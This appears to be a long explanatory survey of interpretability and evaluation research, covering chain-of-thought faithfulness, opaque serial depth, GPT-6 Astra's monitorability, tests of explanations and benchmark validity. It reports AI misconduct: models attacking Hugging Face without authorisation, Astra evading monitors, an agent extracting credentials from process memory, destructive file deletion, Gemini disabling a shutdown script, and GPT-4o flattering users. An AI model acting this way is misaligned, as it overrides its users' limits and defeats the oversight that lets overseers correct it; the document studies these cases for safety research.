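Besides using hints to test whether the text leaves something out, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes, to test whether the model uses what it has written. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. How much the answer depended on the text varied widely from task to task. Paraphrasing did little harm, which suggests that the benefit came from the text's meaning rather than from a hidden code in its exact wording.

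Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the working after every sentence and made the model answer at once. If p(i) is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, the gain from sentence i is

Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i−1)

The sentence with the largest gain is called the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, that gain was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. Depending on the task, this happened 43 to 68 per cent of the way through the text. In Gemma 4 26B, a Google model, the answer was often settled after only 13 to 23 per cent. Both models then continued writing, often rechecking an answer that no longer changed.

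To compare the text on either side of the boundary, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 95 per cent of cases when the altered numbers came after the boundary and in 61 per cent when they came before it. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because when the researchers altered the earlier part they also deleted everything after the boundary, where the model might have caught the errors.

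Rechecking may still be useful, because a check that finds a mistake and changes the answer normally falls before the boundary. The text after the boundary therefore consists largely of checks that found nothing. Before the boundary, the model often changed its answer. Chains of thought that passed through other confident answers first were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final one. Scalena and colleagues also left out questions that the model could already answer correctly without working. Including them would presumably have made more of the text look unnecessary.

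### Reading the answer before the working starts

In other cases a model's answer is settled before it writes a word. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded activations at the last token of the prompt and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two averages, a direction called w, to predict the answers to new questions. They measured success by the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

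This probability was usually above 0.9 on three of the four tasks, including spotting anachronisms, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles. Written reasoning also helped most on the logic puzzles. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent on them, but only from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent on anachronisms. The models seem to have needed their written reasoning for the logic puzzles but not for the other tasks.

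Replacing a model's written reasoning with dots usually didn't change its answer. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a plausible argument for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. Evidently, a model can follow written reasoning even when it could have answered without it.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along w. This changed more answers than steering along random directions of the same length. In one example, the model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers steered at every token of the written reasoning, so the experiment shows that w influences the answer while the model writes, but does not show that the model had decided beforehand. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Steering changed few answers in a reasoning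 model that the team tested separately.

### Why unfaithful text can still be useful

Defenders of monitoring reply that these experiments mostly test easy cases. A model can copy a hinted answer without intermediate steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. Serious misbehaviour, such as breaking into a computer system, usually takes many steps, and a model that cannot do them all in its activations has to write some of them down. To test this, Emmons and colleagues and Deng and colleagues chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor while still succeeding at the tasks.

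Evidence also comes from a real incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. OpenAI has said that its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the activity.

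The reply is convincing for tasks that require long reasoning, but monitoring offers little protection when a harmful act takes only a step or two. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases. The value of monitoring therefore depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and engineers can increase that amount by changing the architecture.

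### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If F stands for the whole stack of layers and h for the vectors, each loop computes

h ← F(h)

The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that uses its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers' worth of computation. The second pass uses the same weights but computes something new, because its input is the output of the first. This saves the memory that 22 more layers would need, but running the model takes about as much computation as running an ordinary 44-layer model.

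A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one written token and the next. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that 32 layers used twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers used once. The larger worry is that developers can sometimes add loops after training. Huginn, a research model, can run 64 loops. But extra loops may not be worth the added computation, and Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought too little improvement.

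### Measuring how far a model can compute without writing

Counting layers is a crude way to compare such designs, because a layer can contain many different things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations that does not pass through anything readable. Since there are many ways to compute the same function, the definition takes the shortest possible arrangement:

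depth = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

Nobody can find the best circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit.

Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a rectifier, which makes 2 operations in a row.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs at the same time (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and applies a rectifier (1), which makes 4.
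- The output multiplies four numbers (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because neurons in the same layer work in parallel. Feeding the output back in for a second run would raise the depth to 18, or leave it at 9 if the output was readable text.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives the approximation

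depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

With 22 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 32,768 tokens, this comes to 22 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,672.

| What the model does | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes a readable token after every pass | 1,672 |
| Loops twice before every token | 3,344 |
| Feeds its vectors back for 1,000 steps without writing | 1,672,000 |

In the first two designs, the depth stays the same no matter how much the model writes. Researchers have built models with the third design, but no developer has confirmed using it in a frontier model.

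The measure depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if nobody can read what passes between the steps, and 1.1 times if people can.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether text counts as readable. It does if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, and developers have not added outputs that lack a human-readable meaning or retrained the model to use the text as a code for something else. Under this rule, anyone who knows the model's design and training plan can work out its opaque serial depth before training starts. But the rule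 still counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning has made it illegible.

A low depth also does not guarantee that a model does little reasoning that isn't written down. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, consulted specialists in circuit complexity, who told him that a limit on depth rules out very little unless the limit is very low. Depth is more useful for noticing a large change in design than for showing that a particular model is safe.

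### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the monitor, Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, received either the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything.

In tests that gave Astra no reason to hide anything, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. When the two models' chains of thought were equally long, much of the gap disappeared at longer lengths, but not in every test. On some health questions, for example, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but it wrote other reasons in its chain of thought, much as in the hint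 experiments. A monitor given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but one given everything generally did worse.

In adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed the models to avoid detection, and Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra showed no ability to hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations". That description is incomplete, because OpenAI also found a decline in the ordinary tests.

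Astra can also solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems to answer without any written working. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model evades monitors in practice. Astra is also better at following instructions about the form of its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, and readers can rely less on reasoning that a model can easily shape on request. For texts of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for its predecessor.

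OpenAI itself found that monitorability declined, but the claim that looping explains the decline comes from the press. Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn repeated this and described looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer. That cannot be true of Astra, since OpenAI's monitors read its chains of thought and the card includes examples. OpenAI does not mention looping in the card's sections on training and monitorability, and Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the company has not categorically confirmed it.

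Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This would fit a model with a few loops but, as Raschka points out, it would also fit one with more ordinary layers. Outsiders cannot use the statement to estimate Astra's depth in numbers, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, added that the statement would be true even if OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later.

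It is also unclear whether the architecture caused the decline. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain why Astra controls its chain of thought better. The company found that this control increased during reinforcement learning and went together with the ability to work without writing. It did not express the same confidence about the cause of that ability, which extra depth would most directly improve. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with depth being a significant factor. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported similar difficulties with their recent models, which gives his view some support, although outsiders do not know how those models are built either.

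## How an explanation is tested and how it can fail

Feature labels, attribution graphs and chains of thought are all used to explain what a model does, but a convincing explanation can still be wrong. Researchers have developed tests for these explanations, ranging roughly from weak to strong.

### Plausibility and prediction

The weakest test is whether an explanation makes sense to a reader. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often show hand-picked examples and leave out the failures, which favours persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

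Predicting what a model will do on new inputs is harder. Barez and colleagues suggest asking two groups of people to predict the model's behaviour, giving only one group the explanation, and measuring the difference between their success rates. If 80 per cent of predictions are right with the explanation and 65 per cent without it, the explanation improved accuracy by 15 percentage points. Few researchers run such studies because they are slow and expensive.

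Neel Nanda described a related test in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for chess problems that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program could solve and grandmasters could not. They extracted concepts from the program and successfully taught them to the grandmasters using selected problems. Nanda knows of no other case in which people have extracted superhuman knowledge from a model.

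Correct predictions do not prove that an explanation describes the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written explanation of how it adds describes carrying the 1. Someone who believed it would predict the model's sums correctly, although the model adds in another way. To rule out such explanations, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal computation.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A researcher who suspects that a circuit produces some behaviour can remove the circuit, or keep it and remove everything else. If M is the model's score on the behaviour, then

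necessity = 1 − M(without the circuit) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(circuit alone) / M(whole model)

Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a task, 36 per cent without the circuit and 63 per cent with only the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then 0.6, the fraction of the original score lost without it, and its sufficiency is 0.7, the fraction kept with only the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

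Both measures can mislead when parts of a network work together or back each other up. Take an imaginary network with only two parts, A and B:

| How the network does the task | Score without A | Score with A alone | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part can do it | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| It needs both parts | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, someone who only removed A would conclude that it does nothing.

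A part can also be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. For example, deleting the embedding table would stop a model from rhyming, but that doesn't make the table a rhyming circuit. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how removing a part affects unrelated behaviours, and comparing the effects with those of removing random parts of the same size.

### Causal abstraction

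Researchers can establish that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior without knowing what the circuit computes. Causal abstraction tests a claim about which algorithm the network uses by checking whether each intermediate step of that algorithm corresponds to something in the network.

The logical function XOR is a convenient example. It takes two inputs, a and b, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is

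p = a OR b

q = a AND b

output = p AND NOT q

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons represent p. The researcher runs the network on the input (0, 0), where p is 0, but replaces those neurons' activations with the ones they have on (1, 0), where p is 1. Because q is still 0, the algorithm predicts that the output will change from 0 to 1. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction, so a perfect match scores 1. Replacing "Texas" features with "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was an informal test of the same kind.

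Causal scrubbing instead tests swaps that should make no difference. If the neurons represent only p, then activations recorded on (1, 0) and (0, 1) should be interchangeable, because p is 1 for both inputs.

### Finding a planted fault

In most of these tests, researchers have no independent way to know the right answer. They can get around this by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the model they had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. Several teams competed to discover its hidden goal, and only some of them could use sparse autoencoders.

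According to Nanda, most of the teams found the goal, and a team with autoencoders won. One member of that team finished before the others had started, so the others formed a separate team, which did less well. There were too few teams to separate the value of the tool from the skill of the people using it, but the contest showed that investigators could find a goal they had not been told about. AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders have since passed a similar test.

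A planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, because researchers deliberately trained the model on it and investigators know there is something to look for.

### One network with 45,543 readings

Researchers usually talk about finding *the* mechanism behind a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests rule out all but one candidate. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that it was small enough to try every possible circuit.

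The researchers first ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 different circuits that still gave every right answer. For each one, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each step might happen. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including at least one for each algorithm. They tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could contain, so there may be many more such mappings.

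The algorithms can differ in substance. Besides the method above, a network could compute XOR with

r = a AND NOT b

s = b AND NOT a

output = r OR s

For the input (1, 1), p and q are 1, while r and s are 0. The two methods reach the same output through different intermediate values. Which method seems to fit can depend on which neurons a researcher groups together and which activations they count as 0 or 1.

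Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values is consistent with the data. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues conclude that these explanations are not identifiable. None of their networks had exactly one circuit reading, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

It is unclear what this implies for a frontier model. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some noise the researchers added, so the data rule out few explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more than that, which might reduce the number further, but it is also much larger, which might increase it, and nobody can list all its circuits to check. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few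 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but say that someone would have to show why.

Some scientists are content with several explanations of the same thing. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough to predict or steer a model, but it is not enough to rule out a hidden computation, because another explanation that fits equally well might include one. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, since many of the XOR circuits were about equally simple.

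### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some spots seemed to respond. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

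*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI models have similar failures. In its simplest example, researchers gave BERT, an early transformer, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because random weights scramble the words in a sentence without erasing them. A probe can still learn that the scrambled version of "awful" tends to go with a bad review. The information is in the activations even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

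Many other methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, have produced explanations of random networks. Even causal abstraction can produce them, particularly if researchers allow very flexible mappings between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations.

The proposed remedy is to run the entire analysis on a comparison network as well. The choice of comparison depends on the claim:

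- Randomising all the weights tests whether the result depends on training.
- Randomising one block of layers tests whether it depends on that block.
- Using a partly trained checkpoint tests whether it depends on the later stages of training.

Suppose a probe is right 78 per cent of the time on a trained model, and less often on each of 20 random copies. If training made no difference, the probability that the trained model would come first out of 21 would be 1/21 (4.8 per cent), so the result just passes the usual 5 per cent threshold. But if the best random copy scores 74 per cent, researchers should not attribute all 28 points above chance to training. For most methods these checks take little compute, because nobody has to retrain the model.

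*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar. Comparison with random networks catches explanations that would fit almost anything, but it can't choose between two explanations of the same trained network. For that, researchers need to ask more questions of the network. The paper defines the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

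where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest possible error. In the imaginary network with two parts, removing A has no effect whether A is useless or a backup for B. Removing B separates these cases, because the network then fails only if A is useless. With a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

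Some researchers object that a network runs one particular algorithm, even if tests cannot distinguish it from others. The paper argues that they still need evidence for that algorithm over the alternatives. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from this requirement. Much of the work with sparse autoencoders and verbalisers is exploratory.

### Finding a mechanism and controlling it

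If researchers have found where a model stores a fact, it seems they should be able to change it there. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". They added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which brought the answer back. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. When the team edited the weights of one such layer, the model gave the new answer they had chosen.

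*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that successfully editing a fact at the layer where tracing placed it doesn't confirm that the fact is stored there, unless editing other layers works less well. The paper found that edits could succeed far from that layer, and that the tracing results were no guide to the best layer to edit. An answer depends on a long chain of computations, and an edit can change it at many points along that chain, so a successful edit is only weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

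Features can respond to intervention in even less obvious ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a case in which a user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed code change. The model lacked the credentials to sign the change and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model searched the computer for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. As it did so, an autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code" became active.

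Anthropic tried both amplifying and suppressing the feature, and the model searched for credentials less often each time. When the feature was suppressed, the model didn't consider searching the memory and carried on by ordinary means. When it was amplified, the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. These results contradict two natural guesses about such a feature. Amplifying it should make the risky behaviour more common if it drives that behaviour, and suppressing it should do so if it acts as a warning.

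In some other cases, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and stronger amplification made it less common. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a risky action and the fact that it is bad. In this account, a small increase makes the action more prominent, and a larger one triggers a refusal. This explanation fits the results, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing them. The main additional evidence is that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative. But even the top two, "hateful" and "disgusted", had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with it.

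Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Its researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action, then steered the model as it continued them. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, so an engineer who chose an intervention by its label would probably have picked the wrong one. When steered towards calm, the model deliberated less before acting.

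### Whether a finding holds in another model

Researchers study particular models but usually want to draw conclusions about models in general. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, says that the field has no principles for deciding when they may do so. Part of the difficulty is deciding what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Trott suggests five ways in which circuits might correspond:

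- *Function:* they do the same job.
- *Position:* they are at a similar depth in the model.
- *Development:* they form at a similar point in training.
- *Relation:* they connect to other components in the same way.
- *Configuration:* they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Only the first criterion is strictly necessary, but each further match makes it more reasonable to treat two circuits as the same. Induction heads do well on most of these criteria. They also perform an operation on token sequences that is plainly useful for predicting text, so researchers have reason to expect them in new models.

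Trott tested position and development on previous-token heads, which supply the information that induction heads need. The test used Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For every head h, Trott measured the average attention from each token to the one before it:

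R(h) = average over i of A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, j) is the proportion of attention that the head gives to token j from token i.

In all four model sizes, heads that specialised in the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they formed somewhat earlier and became more specialised. Their position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

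The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. High correlations are to be expected here, since any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use what the heads collect. The test was also an easy one, because the component was simple and the models shared a design and a dataset. Frontier models don't share a design or a dataset, and outsiders usually can't get several versions of one.

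Findings may not carry over even between versions of one model. Anthropic found that the effect of steering with a feature often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training. This made it hard to explain changes in the model's behaviour by pointing to features that had become more or less active. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if mechanisms differ widely between models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

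### Pragmatic and ambitious research

These difficulties have divided researchers over what to aim for. Nanda entered the field hoping to understand everything important inside a model, and the small network that adds by rotation made this seem possible. He told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". He used to think there was a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously, and now thinks there is a high chance that it will matter moderately.

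Nanda's main argument is that researchers have no realistic way to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it is not deceptive. They would have to understand so much of it that the unexplained remainder could not contain any deception. He doesn't expect any other method to provide such a guarantee either.

His team at Google DeepMind has therefore turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It chooses a task that would show whether a method is useful, then tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. The model always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, so the team did not need to examine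 its activations.

The team has also used simple probes to detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The model often represented a request as harmful even while helping with it, so a probe could detect harmful requests the model failed to refuse. Nanda cautions that few people have yet tried to defeat such probes.

The best argument for this approach is that researchers can use tasks to find out that they are wrong. The team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction of activations without learning whether the improvements mattered. The team thinks that, without practical tasks, it would have struggled to reach its decision to give autoencoders lower priority.

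Potts (2025), who works on language and AI at Stanford, argues for greater ambition in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He also argues that deep causal theories always prove useful eventually, and that doing AI without them would be like practising epidemiology without genetics. A critic of DeepMind's change of direction added that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

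Nanda also uses the comparison with biology, so it helps Potts less than it seems to. Biologists have learned a great deal, but they can't guarantee what an organism will do. Full access to a network isn't enough to understand it, either. Potts's argument about theory is stronger, because researchers can only design tasks for problems they have already thought of.

Potts admits that he has no success story of interpretability making a model safer. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects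 those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

DeepMind's team does not want ambitious research to stop, and it warns that its own tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark even if it catches only models that openly state an intention to lie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that tests of usefulness also need a comparison with random networks. The two camps differ most in how much ambiguity they can accept. A pragmatic researcher can use one of 45,543 interpretations if it predicts what the model does next, but anyone who hopes to certify a model must also know what the others would imply.

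## What tests of behaviour can and cannot establish

Most public knowledge about frontier models comes from giving them tasks and scoring the results. Testers don't need the weights, so they can start on the day a model is released. Researchers call a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule a benchmark. A score describes the answers a model gave under certain conditions, but developers and governments usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can reason or is safe.

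### From a score to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates three parts of a benchmark. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the problems require it and fairly represent the problems people care about. Psychologists, who had the same difficulty with personality tests, say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure.

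Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence of validity. Reviewers who judged the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

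Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so if another model scores 75 per cent, the difference could easily be luck. More questions would reduce this error but would not correct a biased selection of questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A perfect score on it is little evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

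Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with one another. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation for each pair:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two benchmarks rank four models identically except for swapping the top two, ρ is 0.8.

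Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since scores on reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with scores on knowledge tests as with each other. Reasoning and knowledge may still be separate abilities that both improve with better training, just as older children do better than younger ones at both spelling and arithmetic.

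BBQ, a test of bias, asks questions about short passages in which a stereotype suggests an answer that the text may not support. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model, so a company could announce progress on bias when its model had only become better at reading.

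### Success, failure and elicitation

Solving a problem shows that a model can solve that problem under those conditions. The main doubts are whether it had memorised the answer and whether the problem had an easier solution than its designers intended. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or more time. Researchers call these choices elicitation.

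Both difficulties arise in tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a typical test, someone puts an object away, another person moves it unseen, and the model has to predict where the first person will look. GPT-4 did as well as people on published tests of this kind, but those tests were probably in its training data. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Michal Kosinski therefore used 40 newly written tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would.

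Tomer Ullman then changed a classic test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would know what was inside. This suggested that the model had learned the usual wording of the test. But another team found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. In those cases the model seems to have lacked a fact about transparent bags, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could represent beliefs.

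Testers can also check for memorisation by using material that a model has had little chance to learn. In *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports results on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of games at the original's hardest setting, where the best human players win about 85 per cent. At the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier, it won 35 per cent, and the best human players win about 95 per cent. Prior knowledge of the original therefore cannot account for all of the model's skill.

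The effect of elicitation is often difficult to separate from the effect of a better model. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later figure of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the later tests also used stronger scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, so the increase cannot be attributed to the model alone.

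Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds on average once in ten tries has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9²⁰). That may be enough for a mathematician who can check each attempt, but not for someone who has to rely on a single answer.

### A famous conjecture and a cluttered chart

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that if a map is defined by n polynomials in n variables and the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant, then the map has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Fable had disproved it for three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician confirms that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no map with an inverse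 can do. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

Fable could not have memorised a counterexample that nobody knew. Other models have had similar successes. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics and scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark.

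Yet within weeks of the disproof, the AGI Friday newsletter article *Fable Falls On Its Face* described a question that Fable got wrong and Google's Gemini got right. Sol, an OpenAI model, got it right on only some attempts. Such simple mistakes may be becoming less important. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining unevenness in a later version of Fable is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe.

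Epoch AI looked for these weaknesses in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate well.

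In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

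Models can do some of Epoch's work despite these results. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the tasks that models pass leaves a test made up of tasks they fail. Allowing only one attempt, without help, is also a choice about elicitation, but it is sensible if the question is whether a model could replace an employee.

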